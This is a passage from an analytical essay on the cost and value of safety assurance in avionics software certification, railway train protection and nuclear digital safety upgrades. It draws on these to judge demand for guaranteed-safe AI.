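Between 2013 and 2017, a Brazilian company developed Level A software for a fly-by-wire system, in which computers move an aircraft's control surfaces in response to the pilot. At the start, the company used COCOMO II, a general-purpose cost model, to estimate that the project would take 140,000 lines of code and 1,257 person-months. According to its records, the project took 170,000 lines and 1,780 person-months, which is 42% more effort than planned (the published account puts the error at 40%).

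The model seems to have underestimated the effort because of the company's inputs. The account instead suggests that it failed because it has no setting for the 71 objectives of Level A. With 170,000 lines instead of 140,000, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months, so the wrong guess about size explains more than half of the overrun. The company also left out the model's 14% penalty for a tight schedule. Including it raises the prediction to about 1,780 person-months, which is what the project took. Such a close match is partly luck, since the schedule slipped from 31 months to 54.

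These numbers allow a rough estimate of *c*. For this project the model added 26% for very high reliability and 23% for heavy documentation, which compound to 55%. If DO-178C also caused all the effort the model failed to predict after the correction for size, the multiplier is about 1.8 relative to equally complex software with ordinary reliability and documentation. This excludes the further 34% the model added for complexity, a cost the company would have had with or without certification.

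All of those settings depend on the engineers' judgement, and it is unclear whether the recorded hours include work by the American supplier that wrote the low-level software. Even so, 1.8 is much closer to AFuzion's figures than to a multiplier of 5.9. The project averaged five lines per working day, well inside the Eurocontrol range for Level A. That range may therefore fairly describe how slowly Level A software is written but be a poor guide to how much of the slowness comes from certification.

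Budget shares are consistent with this. In a survey for a European research project, avionics companies estimated that verification and certification, including all reviews and testing, took 40% of the total project budget on average. Only ten of the 29 companies approached answered, some of them partially. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) puts testing and review at more than half of the cost of developing avionics software. *Architecture Models Refinements for Software Development of Critical Real-time Embedded Systems* (2019) reports an estimate of 70% from avionics companies, but that includes rework, mostly to correct mistakes made early in development. The same companies attributed 70% of the cost of a whole system to software, so this work, including the rework, came to about 49% of the system's cost, not far from the survey's 40%.

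These shares also limit the multiplier. A project that spends 40% of its budget on verification and certification would still cost 60% as much if it dropped every review and test, so those activities multiply its cost by at most 1.7. With a share of 70%, the limit is 3.3. For verification alone to multiply the cost by 5.9, a Level A project would have to spend at least 83% of its budget on verification.

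### What companies said they would stop paying for

In 1999, after industry complaints about the cost of certification, NASA and the FAA sent a questionnaire to 416 engineers and managers at more than 70 American companies (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999, *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*). Of the 300 replies, 292 were complete enough to analyse. NASA and the FAA asked how much time and money each respondent's company would devote to several activities if DO-178B did not require them. This is close to asking whether *w*, the most the company would pay, is at least *c*.

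| Activity | Called the cost substantial | Would spend the same or almost as much if free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% |
| Independent checking | 47% | 59% |
| Qualifying software tools | 36% | under 37% |
| MC/DC (Level A only) | 68% | 24% |

Most companies would apparently keep paying for the first three. For example, 55% of respondents called the cost of traceability substantial, yet two-thirds would go on spending about as much on it. Nearly all of them used the links in their own work, to check that tests covered every requirement or to see what a change would affect. Quality assurance seemed cheaper to people whose companies had many products approved, which fits Lange's point about experience.

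MC/DC is the activity most closely tied to the top level, and it has the least support. Only 24% of respondents with Level A experience would maintain their spending on it, while 71% would spend substantially less or nothing. About 48% rated it somewhat or extremely valuable, so at least half of those who saw value in it would not maintain their spending.

Their experience of errors helps to explain this, since about 71% said that MC/DC never or rarely found any. But of the 116 who had found errors with it, 21 said that some were critical to safety. Makers will underbuy a measure that seldom finds anything but occasionally prevents a disaster if passengers and others bear most of the loss. The survey is therefore fair evidence that makers would not pay for MC/DC at its 1999 price, but it doesn't show that the public would be better off without it.

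Tool qualification means showing that a software tool can be trusted before relying on its output. Most respondents with experience of it called the cost small or negligible, and many had found errors in their tools that way. More than 63% would still have cut the effort substantially or dropped it. Several thought well-known commercial tools should be exempt.

Forty per cent of respondents said that they produced at least some documents only for certification and did not use them in development. More than half had to update documents near the end of a project even though the changes did not affect safety or maintenance, and in most of those cases the updates delayed approval. Seeking approval in several countries adds to the cost because, as Lange notes, work that satisfies one authority may need changes for another. A company that makes those changes is paying for access to a second market.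 Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification costs at Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, had exceeded product development costs for the first time, partly because of hurdles to multinational approval.

The answers were hypothetical, and they came from employees of the makers (about three-quarters worked for suppliers of airborne equipment), not from airlines or passengers. Costs have also changed since 1999, when several respondents already reported lower MC/DC costs once they had suitable tools. Tools also mattered when Dmitriev and colleagues designed a reduced process for research and prototype aircraft that did not need certification, because they chose objectives partly by how easily a tool could meet them. They kept structural coverage, which software could measure while reusing existing tests, but left out the strictest controls on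 documents and changes, which might have slowed prototyping. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes other companies that have used automated formal verification to save on writing tests by hand.

### Moving functions from software into hardware

What companies did is better evidence than what they said they would do, and avionics makers once had an unusual opportunity to avoid certification. DO-178B applied only to software. Regulators thought engineers could examine and test hardware as part of the whole system, so electronic circuits did not have to meet the standard's objectives. But instead of writing a program for a processor, a designer can put the same logic into a custom chip or a programmable one, whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture.

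According to Hilderman, companies moved functions from software into hardware to avoid software certification. Regulators closed this loophole in 2005, when the FAA, EASA and other authorities adopted DO-254, a standard for airborne electronic hardware. Lange says that although DO-254 appears to cover all hardware, the FAA at first applied it only to custom and programmable chips, the parts that could take over work from software.

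This is the fourth of the five tests, an effort to escape a stricter classification. Moving a function from software into a chip does not make its failure less dangerous, since spoilers that fail to rise endanger the aircraft just as much whether the fault is in a program or a circuit. A company that redesigned a product only to avoid DO-178B must therefore have valued the assurance at no more than its cost minus the cost of the redesign.

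But Hilderman gives no examples or numbers, and the motive is hard to establish from outside. Circuits can be faster than software, and simple ones are easier to test thoroughly, so some designers would have chosen them even with no certification to avoid. The account is evidence that a consultant in the field knew of the behaviour, but not of how common it was.

The introduction of DO-254 also provides evidence on whether makers adopt assurance before it is mandated. If they had already been developing their chips with similar rigour because they or their customers wanted it, the new standard would have cost them little. Lange says it can raise the cost of a programme by 400% or more. Her employer sells DO-254 services, so that figure is probably near the top of the range, and it includes the cost of beginners' mistakes as well as the assurance itself. It still suggests that some makers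 had paid for very little of this assurance before it was required.

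## Official cost-benefit appraisals of railway signalling

For railway signalling, governments have estimated both the cost of assurance and the value of the extra safety, whereas avionics makers' records show only the cost. Britain and the United States each had to decide whether to make railways install equipment that stops a train when its driver makes a mistake. In both countries, the estimated cost was far higher than the estimated value of preventing the accidents. The US required the equipment anyway, and Britain chose a cheaper alternative.

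### What a railway buys at SIL 4

The interlocking is the core of a signalling system. It holds a signal at red unless the points ahead are locked in position and no conflicting route is open to another train.

A single computer could clear a signal wrongly if one of its parts failed, so suppliers often use three, which do the same calculation and vote. If one result differs, the system uses the result from the other two. If no two results match, the signals go to red, which delays trains but is safe. If each computer gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two of the three will be wrong in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. Voting cannot catch a programming mistake that all three computers share, so the software still depends on the SIL 4 methods and on independent assessment.

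Main-line railways buy their interlockings at SIL 4, so their accounts show the price of a whole system, not the extra cost of SIL 4 over a lower level. That price also covers much besides safety, as the *Signalling market study* (2021) shows. The study is by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates Britain's railways and enforces competition law on them. It found that Network Rail, which runs the main lines, was spending £800–900 million a year on signalling. Between 2014 and 2019 Network Rail paid about £412,000 per "signalling equivalent unit", a standard measure of the amount of equipment. It paid less on average when suppliers competed for a project than when it awarded the work directly.

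Competition is limited. ORR projected that Siemens and Alstom would take about 90% of spending on major projects in 2019–2024, up from about 70% in 1999–2004. They own the rights to Solid State Interlocking, a design that the state-owned British Rail developed in the 1980s. Adapting its own interlocking for Britain would cost a rival £15–20 million and usually take three to five years, though ORR saw evidence of up to ten. At a profit margin of 10%, which ORR thought high for a newcomer, the rival would need £200 million of contracts to recover £20 million.

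The rival also needs a sponsor inside Network Rail, generally a regional manager willing to try the product on a new project. These managers have little reason to volunteer, because a new product can delay their work and their engineers have to learn to maintain it. Network Rail has also given weight to whether a product is already approved when comparing bids.

Some of the £15–20 million probably pays for compatibility with British practice rather than a higher level of safety. Network Rail told ORR that it had struggled to introduce interlockings from other European markets that "easily met the safety requirements", because their software needed extensive redesign to follow British signalling principles.

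Railways are trying to make SIL 4 cheaper. If safety software runs only on its maker's own computers, a railway has to go back to the same supplier when the computers wear out. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Safe Computing Platforms* describes German work on an alternative. The SIL4 Cloud study concluded that a certifiable platform for safety software could run in a private cloud, and the Cloud4Rail project is now building a trackside demonstration. Europe's Rail's *Demonstrator implementation phase 3 concluded and test results consolidated* (2026) describes a similar July 2026 demonstrator for use on board trains. It puts applications up to SIL 4 and ordinary services on one computing platform that is not tied to a single vendor, which is meant to cut lifetime costs and introduce new features faster. Buyers would want cheaper SIL 4 whether they valued it or simply had no choice about it.

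### Positive Train Control in the United States

Positive Train Control (PTC) slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, exceed a speed limit, enter a work zone or run through a switch left in the wrong position. In 1970, after a head-on collision in Connecticut killed four people, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked for a study of automatic train control, and it made similar requests for decades. Railroads developed and tested several systems but used them only on a limited scale, according to *Positive Train Control* (2013), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

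In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded with a law that required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or certain toxic materials. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had to write the detailed rule and appraise it. The FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (Roskind 2009) estimated costs and benefits over 20 years, discounted at either 3% or 7% a year.

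| | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $13.21bn | $9.55bn |
| Safety benefit | $674m | $440m |
| Benefit per dollar of expected cost | 5.1 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Benefit per dollar, low-cost case | 7.2 cents | 6.5 cents |
| Benefit per dollar, high-cost case | 3.0 cents | 2.7 cents |

The appraisal valued each death prevented at $6 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure at the time. Preventing deaths and injuries made up 70% of the benefit, and preventing property damage made up most of the rest. For PTC to break even at the 3% discount rate, each death prevented would have to be valued at about $165 million, with the values for injuries raised in proportion. Even at the department's current value of $14.2 million, and without adjusting costs for inflation, the benefits would cover only 10% of the expected cost.

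Very little of the $13.21 billion was for software. The appraisal put central offices and development at $283 million, about 2% of the total. Maintenance accounted for 64%, and equipment on the track and in locomotives made up the rest. Equipment prices may include some of the suppliers' certification costs, but most of the money was for installing and maintaining equipment across a huge network. Even a generous valuation of PTC would therefore be a poor guide to the value of SIL 4 evidence.

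Roskind said that the costs would far exceed the benefits and that the law gave the FRA no latitude to avoid the rule. The cost is therefore not a lower limit on what the FRA's economists thought the safety was worth. It could still reflect what Congress thought it was worth, since legislators may want to prevent another crash like Chatsworth at almost any price. But Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a university research centre in Virginia, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the congressional hearings and committee reports, so the law is weak evidence of how much Congress valued the safety.

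The railroads' earlier reluctance to install PTC shows that *w* was clearly below *c*, but given these figures, it rules out little besides a very high *w*. Even if a railroad had paid for every death, injury and dollar of damage at the official values, PTC would have saved it only a twentieth of the system's cost. A company that cared about its passengers exactly as much as the government did would therefore have refused too.

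PTC might also have paid for itself in other ways. Resor, Smith and Patel estimated benefits of $2.2–3.8 billion a year once the system was fully in place, and an annual return on investment of 44–160%. Those benefits included savings for shippers, which the railroads might not have been able to keep. Roskind accepted that fuel savings, better dispatching and freight shifted from road to rail could close the gap between benefits and costs within 20 to 25 years, but warned that cautious braking might reduce capacity at first. Railroad representatives told Congress that PTC would bring no business benefits and that other technologies could deliver such benefits. The railroads' limited use of PTC before 2008 suggests that they believed this.

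American railroads had been through a similar episode before. From the 1920s, orders from the federal regulator led them to install automatic train stop and related systems on a significant part of the network. After the Second World War passenger traffic declined, and the railroads discontinued many of these systems with the regulator's permission. Collisions that the equipment could have prevented continued. This is what one would expect if the rule had produced the spending, but the railroads were short of money and had fewer passengers to protect, which could also explain why they dropped the systems.

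PTC took 12 years to deploy. GAO reported estimates that freight railroads would spend about $8 billion and commuter railroads, most of them public bodies, at least $2 billion. The railroads had to develop more than 20 major components, and some worried that the FRA had too few staff to certify the systems on time. Most railroads expected to miss the 2015 deadline. METRO Magazine's *Feds Propose Amendments to PTC to Establish Strict Safety Standards for Rail* (2024) records that PTC was working on every required route by December 2020.

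Railroads' choices since then are more revealing, because PTC has now been developed and extending it to another line should cost less than the first lines did. In 2013 GAO put the mileage that needed PTC at over 60,000. Rush and Moscoso (2026), of the railroads' trade association, give a PTC total of 57,536 route-miles, just over 40% of the network, in *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*. The two totals may not cover quite the same lines, but nothing in them suggests that railroads have extended PTC far beyond what the law requires. They may have held back partly because PTC disrupts traffic. In *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, written for the FRA, Vieira (2026) acknowledges the safety benefits but says that today's systems can significantly affect railroad operations.

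### Britain's cheaper alternative

The most common known cause of fatal train collisions and derailments in Europe is a driver missing a red signal. In *The economics of railway safety*, Evans (2013) attributes 61 of the 167 fatal collisions and derailments with known causes between 1990 and 2010 to this error. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) prevents these accidents by continuously checking the train's speed and braking if the driver does not.

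After a collision at Clapham Junction in London in 1988, British Rail studied installing automatic train protection (ATP) across its whole network, although ATP would not have prevented that accident (*Signalling system evolution and historical context*). In 1995 the transport secretary told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). The government decided against general installation. *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain* (1996) reviewed the decision and explained that ATP would certainly save lives, but its costs far outweighed its benefits.

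Instead, regulations in August 1999 required the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It applies the brakes at selected places, such as signals that guard junctions, if a train passes a red signal or approaches too fast, but it does not monitor speed between those places. The government published a cost-benefit assessment with the regulations, according to Hansard (2000).

Two months later, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and 31 people died. A similar accident at Southall had killed seven in 1997. The public inquiries into the two crashes jointly investigated train protection and called for full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h (Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*). They accepted TPWS as a stopgap for no more than ten years.

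Railtrack, then the network's owner, was due to fit TPWS at 12,000 critical signals and speed restrictions by the end of 2002. Its income came from train companies' access charges and, directly or indirectly, from the taxpayer. TPWS has lasted well beyond its expected ten years, and Railway Gazette calls it the most prevalent train protection system on Britain's main lines. It covers about 40% of the network, mostly high-risk places, and has cut the risk from missed signals, speeding and buffer-stop collisions by 60%.

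Once TPWS was in place, the case for ATP became much weaker. Assuming ATP would eliminate all of this risk, adding it to a railway that already has TPWS would remove only the remaining 40%, at almost the same cost. A system that would have returned 50p in safety benefits for every pound spent now returns 20p. Sellers of guaranteed-safe AI could face the same difficulty if a cheap safeguard already removes most of the risk, because a complete guarantee would then add little.

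The British decision is better evidence of public demand than the American one, because ministers saw an estimate and were free to refuse. They turned down ATP at its price, which sets a rough upper limit on what they would pay for it in 1995. The accidents then raised the political value of the equipment, though its engineering had not changed. *Evaluating train protection systems*, by Riddington, Beck and Cowie, grew out of work for the joint inquiry and discusses why this value is hard to appraise. The normal method multiplies the loss in an accident by its probability, so one crash that kills 30 people counts the same as 30 accidents that kill one person each.

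Evans points out that Britain, the EU and the US all officially value a death prevented on the railway at the same figure as one prevented on the road. Yet legal and political pressure often leads them to adopt railway measures whose safety benefits are well below their costs. Train protection is the best-documented case. An official appraisal therefore shows the value that the state has set for a small reduction in risk, and the decision that follows may imply a higher one. Neither shows what a train company would have bought on its own initiative, because an appraisal adds up everyone's losses without separating out those the company would bear.

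### The European Train Control System

Britain is now getting full ATP as part of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends a train's permission to proceed to a screen in the cab and uses an onboard computer to enforce it. European governments wanted a common standard so that trains could cross borders without carrying a separate system for each country. The joint inquiry wanted ETCS for safety and expected it to be introduced soon.

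Twenty years later, the Office of Rail and Road counted three individual projects, on the Cambrian line, Thameslink and the western part of Crossrail, and one major contract, for the East Coast main line. Railway Gazette still describes the European Train Control System and other automatic train protection on the British main line as limited in scale.

Network Rail's main reason for buying ETCS is that its existing equipment is wearing out. About 65% of lineside signalling assets were due to expire within 15 years of ORR's study, which could mean five to six times as much renewal work. Replacing them like for like was unaffordable. ETCS needs less trackside equipment, and Network Rail set a long-term target of £190,000 per unit for digital signalling, compared with the £412,000 it had been paying. Even at the target price, doing five to six times as much work would raise total spending to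 2.3 to 2.8 times its previous level.

The programme is also meant to add capacity, reduce delays and improve safety. If it meets its cost target, Network Rail will get continuous train protection for less than half of what the old signalling cost. That purchase would not show that Network Rail would pay anything for the extra safety, and the money is largely public. If the programme misses the target, the choice between renewing old equipment and installing ETCS could be better evidence of demand for safety, because the extra protection would then add to the cost.

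### Metros that buy capacity

The FRA's rule did not apply to rapid transit systems such as the New York subway. The subway and many other metros have nevertheless spent years installing communications-based train control (CBTC) on some of their busiest lines, partly to replace old signals and partly to run more trains.

Conventional signalling divides the track into fixed sections and detects only whether a train is somewhere inside one. The next train must be able to stop before the section begins, even if the train ahead is about to leave it. With CBTC, each train reports its position by radio, and a computer lets the next train follow at a safe braking distance from that position. If the sections are 300 metres long and trains travel at 15 metres a second, this can cut the gap between trains by up to 20 seconds. On a line with a train every 140 seconds, the full 20-second cut would raise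 capacity from about 26 trains an hour to 30, if stations and terminals can handle them.

The saving comes from giving up empty track between trains, which used to protect passengers from a collision. The computer's calculation has to provide that protection instead, so the operator needs strong evidence that the calculation is right. Some suppliers, notably in Paris, have used formal proof to provide part of that evidence. A metro that wants the capacity of CBTC therefore has to pay for the safety evidence, whereas railroads installing PTC had to pay for safety and perhaps lose some capacity.

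Suppose a new signalling system costs £500 million, including £50 million for safety evidence, and the extra trains it allows are worth £700 million to the operator. The operator will buy it, and would drop the project only if the evidence cost more than £250 million. None of these figures is the operator's willingness to pay for the evidence itself. Measuring that would require offering the operator the same extra trains without the evidence, for £50 million less, and seeing whether it refused. An operator that feared a collision might well refuse, but nobody can make the offer as long as regulators insist on the evidence.

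Dalrymple's case for guaranteed-safe AI is more like the sale of communications-based train control (CBTC) than like positive train control (PTC), because customers would accept the guarantee in order to use the AI. They would not need to value safety more than the American railroads did. The developer would have to offer an AI useful enough to cover the cost of its guarantee, and would lose the sale if the regulator accepted cheaper evidence from a competitor.

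## Business cases and upgrade decisions in nuclear control

Owners of American nuclear plants face a choice like that of the metros. Digital protection equipment would cost less to run than their analogue equipment, but they can install it only after satisfying the regulator that it is safe. Unlike a metro that needs more trains, they can also keep their old equipment, because it still meets the rules, and many have done so for decades. Either they saw little value in better equipment, or they wanted it but the price and uncertainty of approval put them off.

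### What the protection system does

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as pressure, water level and flow. If one of them passes its limit, the system inserts the control rods to shut down the reactor. Related systems start the emergency cooling pumps and close valves to keep radioactive material inside.

*Business Case Analysis for Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control System Modernizations* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2020), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, examines this equipment at Limerick, a two-unit plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the equipment dates from the plant's construction. The gauges are in a separate room, so four times a day an operator goes there, writes down the readings, checks them with a supervisor and types them into a database.

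Safety equipment is expensive to replace partly because of the rules on how suppliers make it. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally expects a supplier to develop such equipment specifically for nuclear use, under a quality assurance programme that covers design, purchasing, testing and records. According to *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022), this can make custom-built components prohibitively expensive. Suppliers also spread the cost over few units. If the quality work on a sensor costs $5 million, it adds $100,000 to the price of each sensor when the supplier sells 50, but only $100 when it sells 50,000. For a major digital replacement, the owner must also ask the NRC to amend the plant's licence.

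### Common-cause failure

Like railway interlockings, protection systems have redundant channels, and a mistake in their shared software can disable all the channels at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose a system has four channels, and any two can shut down the reactor. If each channel independently fails on one demand in 1,000, the chance that three or more fail together is about four in a billion. Suppose the channels also share software with an error that disables all of them on one demand in 100,000. The system then fails about 2,500 times as often, and adding channels that run the same program would not help.

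The usual remedy is a second system of a different design. If the first system fails on one demand in 100,000 and the second fails independently on one in 100, both fail together on one in 10 million. At Limerick, the new protection system will run on one digital platform and the backup functions on another. The owner pays for the second system largely because nobody can show with enough confidence how rarely the first system's software will fail.

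In *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Thomas and Scarola (2018) suggest testing simple devices exhaustively. A device with a total of 20 on/off inputs and stored values has about a million possible combinations, and a machine can test them all. Larger programs have too many combinations for this. Mathematical analysis, as used on the software at Darlington in Canada and Sizewell B in England, can find mistakes that tests miss, but it cannot correct a wrong specification that every channel shares.

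Some suppliers have moved the logic into programmable chips, as avionics makers did. Nuclear Engineering International reported in November 2012 that this pleased regulators because the chips were less prone to software errors. Thomas and Scarola argue that this does not remove the problem, because engineers use software to design the chips' logic, which can therefore contain the same kinds of mistake.

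The NRC's policy on common-cause failure dates from 1993. In May 2023 the commissioners agreed to widen it, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)*, so that applicants can use risk estimates to justify how much diversity a system needs. In principle, a quantitative guarantee could therefore save a plant's owner the cost of a second system, if the NRC accepted it as evidence that the plant didn't need one.

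### What upgrades have cost

Oconee, a three-unit plant in South Carolina, was the first in the US to convert its reactor protection, emergency actuation and nuclear instrumentation systems to digital. The 2012 article estimated the total cost at about $300 million by adding an allowance for overruns to the $250 million given in news reports.

| Project | Scope | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | Three safety systems at each of three units | About $300m | 2012 estimate, with one unit still to finish |
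| Diablo Canyon, California | First phase of a partial protection upgrade | About $25m | 2012 forecast |
| Average worldwide | The same three systems as Oconee, per unit | About $100m | 2012 informal survey |
| Limerick | Several safety systems and the control rooms, two units | $167m | 2026 announcement, before installation |

These totals include equipment, engineering, installation, documents and dealings with the regulator, so none of them is *c*, the cost of the assurance alone. The article gives some idea of how much being the first project of its kind adds to the cost. Much of Oconee's money reportedly went on the first unit, and regulatory delays explained much of the overrun. Some people in the industry had estimated as little as $25 million a unit, but according to the article, only a company that bought for a whole fleet at once and did much of the engineering and regulatory work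 itself could achieve that.

Limerick's figure of $83.5 million a unit is lower than Oconee's, even before adjusting for more than a decade of inflation. But Limerick's figure predates the installation, so the final cost could be higher, as it was at Oconee, which cost much more than its owner first expected.

### What the business case counts

Hunton and colleagues set out to show that such an upgrade could pay for itself. They used the plant's work orders and purchasing records to forecast the cost of keeping the old equipment, then estimated what a digital system would save. The digital system tests itself continuously, which replaces many manual tests. It also displays the readings in the control room, so the operator no longer has to make four rounds a day, and it has fewer parts to stock and repair.

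The plant's actual figures are confidential, and the published ones are altered to show only the general scale. Schumacher (2024), in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*, summarises them:

| Item | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Capital cost, two units | $70–120m |
| Staff positions the plant could cut | 8–12 |
| Contract labour saved | 4,000–6,000 hours a year |
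| Total direct savings | More than $4m a year |
| Payback period | 12–15 years |
| Annual rate of return | 12–18% |
| Net present value | $50–80m |

Net present value is what the future savings are worth today, minus the cost of the project. Here it is comfortably positive.

The return depends heavily on old parts becoming more expensive. If the savings were the same every year and took 12 years to repay the investment, the return could not exceed 8.3% a year, however long the plant ran. For the return to reach 12–18%, the savings have to grow steeply. Most of that growth probably comes from rising parts prices, since the method includes a forecast of how fast they will increase as suppliers disappear.

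None of these results includes a safety benefit. Schumacher lists savings in labour, materials and inventory, but no value for a lower risk of accidents. Hunton and colleagues say the existing systems have "performed their intended function admirably", so the owner may have seen little risk left to remove. Constellation (2026), which owns Limerick, likewise promoted the project's reliability, diagnostics and cyber resilience when it announced the NRC's approval.

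Another choice at Limerick is more direct evidence of how the owner values a higher grade. The plant has a backup system that shuts down the reactor if the main protection system fails to. The existing backup is safety-grade, but federal rules require only that it be independent of the main system and different in design. The upgrade moves the backup's functions to an ordinary control platform that is not safety-grade. Whatever the original reason for buying the higher grade, the owner chose not to buy it again. This choice doesn't isolate the effect of price, because the plant needed a different platform for its backup functions anyway, and combining them with other controls saves on training and spare parts.

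In *Pilot Business Case Analysis for Digital Infrastructure*, Hunton, England and colleagues (2023) analysed an upgrade of 22 control subsystems, some of them safety-related, at Comanche Peak, a two-unit plant in Texas. They included the electricity sales that the plant would lose if old controls broke down and forced it to stop. The published figures, which have been altered, give a payback period of 17.8 years and a net present value of $74 million if the plant runs for another 30 years, or $685 million if it runs for 50. About nine-tenths of the larger value comes from the last 20 years. An owner who expects to close the plant sooner has much less reason to upgrade, even though the reactor needs protection for as long as it runs.

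### Three plants, three outcomes

*Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, Herrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Department of Energy awarded Limerick's owner $50 million to share the cost of the safety upgrade and associated control room work. This was 30% of the $167 million total. The department also paid for research on the design, the business case and the licence application.

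The NRC accepted the application for review on 9 December 2022. Constellation later replaced the entire application with a new version. According to NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), the agency issued the licence amendments on 2 January 2026, just over three years after acceptance. Constellation plans to install the equipment in phases during refuelling outages.

Florida Power & Light applied in July 2022 to replace the same three kinds of system at Turkey Point that Oconee had replaced. It chose a platform that the NRC had already approved. The supplier, Framatome (2022), said this approval would speed up the review of an application that matches Florida Power & Light's in scope and date. The NRC accepted the application in October, but the following May the company wrote in *Request Temporary Suspension of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2023) that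 it had to reduce the scope of the project because of "unforeseen material supply issues". It hoped to resubmit that December. Instead it withdrew the application in June 2024, saying only in *Withdrawal of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2024) that it was still evaluating the project and had decided not to proceed "at this time".

Comanche Peak's owner, Vistra, has moved more slowly. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) says its work helped get the full upgrade into Vistra's plans. Hunton and Lawrie (2024), in *Integrated Operations for Nuclear*, add that the business case helped win initial project approvals. But their follow-up work concerns the control platform for non-safety functions and an AI tool that drafts engineering reports.

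### Why owners held back

By 2020 the NRC had introduced a streamlined review for digital safety systems, but owners were still reluctant to use it. Hunton and colleagues blame uncertainty about licensing and cost. They describe an upgrade begun in the 2000s that took more than ten years and cost more than $200 million, far beyond what its owner had planned. They don't name the plant, but the upgrade resembles the one at Oconee. Owners also didn't want to be the first to try the new process on a major safety system.

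Uncertainty about approval can stop an upgrade that looks profitable. Suppose an upgrade would save an owner $100 million in today's money and should cost $80 million, but there is a one-in-five chance that trouble with approval will push the cost to $200 million. The expected cost is then $104 million, so the owner does nothing. Either a $50 million grant or evidence that settled the approval question in advance would reverse the decision. Even an owner who placed no value on extra safety would pay up to $20 million for that evidence.

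Thomas and Scarola offer some support for this explanation. Some owners, they say, postponed upgrades because of common-cause failure and spent heavily on maintaining the old systems instead, so they were evidently willing to spend money on their protection systems. The 2012 article also reports that plants in Europe and Asia had switched to digital controls much faster. In France, Rolls-Royce had won a $325 million contract to re-equip much of the national fleet. But France has a single nuclear operator that can spread the engineering cost over many similar reactors, so its regulator may not be the main reason for the difference.

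Other evidence suggests that owners had little interest in better protection for its own sake. The 2012 article put the chance that a US plant would upgrade its protection system within ten years at about 50%, compared with up to 80% for the reactor's control system. It attributed the difference to profits, because better controls prevent unplanned shutdowns, whereas new protection systems "do not normally add much to the bottom line". Control systems also tend to face fewer regulatory obstacles, so approval costs may explain part of the gap. The author worked for a company that sold monitoring technology to nuclear plants, which makes the low estimate for protection systems more credible than the optimism elsewhere in the article. The article predicted a wave of upgrades from about mid-2015, but five years later Hunton and colleagues were still trying to explain why owners held back.

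Turkey Point suggests that approval is not the only obstacle to upgrades. Its owner had the streamlined review and an approved platform, but ran into supply problems. Idaho National Laboratory's account also comes from a programme set up to help existing plants modernise, and owners may find it easier to blame the regulator than to say that an upgrade was not worth the money.

The evidence best fits the view that approval requirements suppressed demand for digital equipment. Owners wanted the equipment for lower labour costs and parts they could still buy, not for greater safety. They would have accepted assurance as part of the price, as the metros did, if they had known the price in advance. Such owners might therefore buy a guarantee that made approval cheaper or more predictable, if the regulator had agreed to accept it.

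### Qualifying ordinary equipment for nuclear use

Owners can avoid some of the cost of custom-built equipment by buying an industrial product and showing that it is good enough. In the US this is called commercial-grade dedication. The manufacturer, the plant owner or a third party can do the work if its quality assurance programme meets NRC rules. Guerra and colleagues describe the process, which for a digital pressure sensor would go roughly as follows.

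1. Engineers work out what the sensor must do for safety, and which of its properties matter for that. These "critical characteristics" may be physical, such as its size and materials, or concern its performance, such as accuracy and response time. Because the sensor contains software, they also include dependability, which covers how the manufacturer designed, developed and tested the product and how it has performed in use.
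2. They set a criterion for accepting each characteristic.
3. They check the sensor against the criteria. They can test it, assess the manufacturer's quality programme, watch the manufacturer's work at agreed points or examine the product's operating record. The rules limit how they may combine these methods.
4. If the sensor passes, the plant may use it for the safety function.

Dependability is the difficult part, because testing the finished sensor reveals little about how its software was written. The engineers need the manufacturer's development records, and a company that sells thousands of sensors to chemical plants has little reason to share them with a nuclear customer who wants six. The American Nuclear Society said in its introduction to a June 2025 conference panel that the nuclear market was too small to justify manufacturers' time. In most cases the work was the first of its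 kind, and its cost, duration and success were uncertain.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, proposed a shortcut in its guidance NEI 17-06 for the many industrial products that already have an IEC 61508 certificate. The certificate and its accompanying safety manual can satisfy the dependability criteria, though engineers still have to check the hardware. The certified safety integrity level (SIL) must be at least as high as the application requires. The certifier must also be accredited by an approved body, and representatives of the US nuclear industry must regularly observe that body's work.

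The guidance draws on research by the Electric Power Research Institute into how well certification works, including a field study of certified equipment. The NRC has endorsed the guidance in Regulatory Guide 1.250.

Other countries treat the same certificate differently. France accepts it for simple devices, with SIL 1 for the least critical safety class and SIL 3 for the most critical, but also audits the designer. It rejects certificates based on a product's operating record. An expert from a Swedish plant told Guerra and colleagues that such certificates would be more useful, though Swedish plants don't formally rely on any certificates. Britain neither requires a certificate nor treats one as sufficient. These differences divide an already small market. Aviation has more suppliers of purpose-built equipment partly because American and European authorities accept each other's aircraft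 certification.

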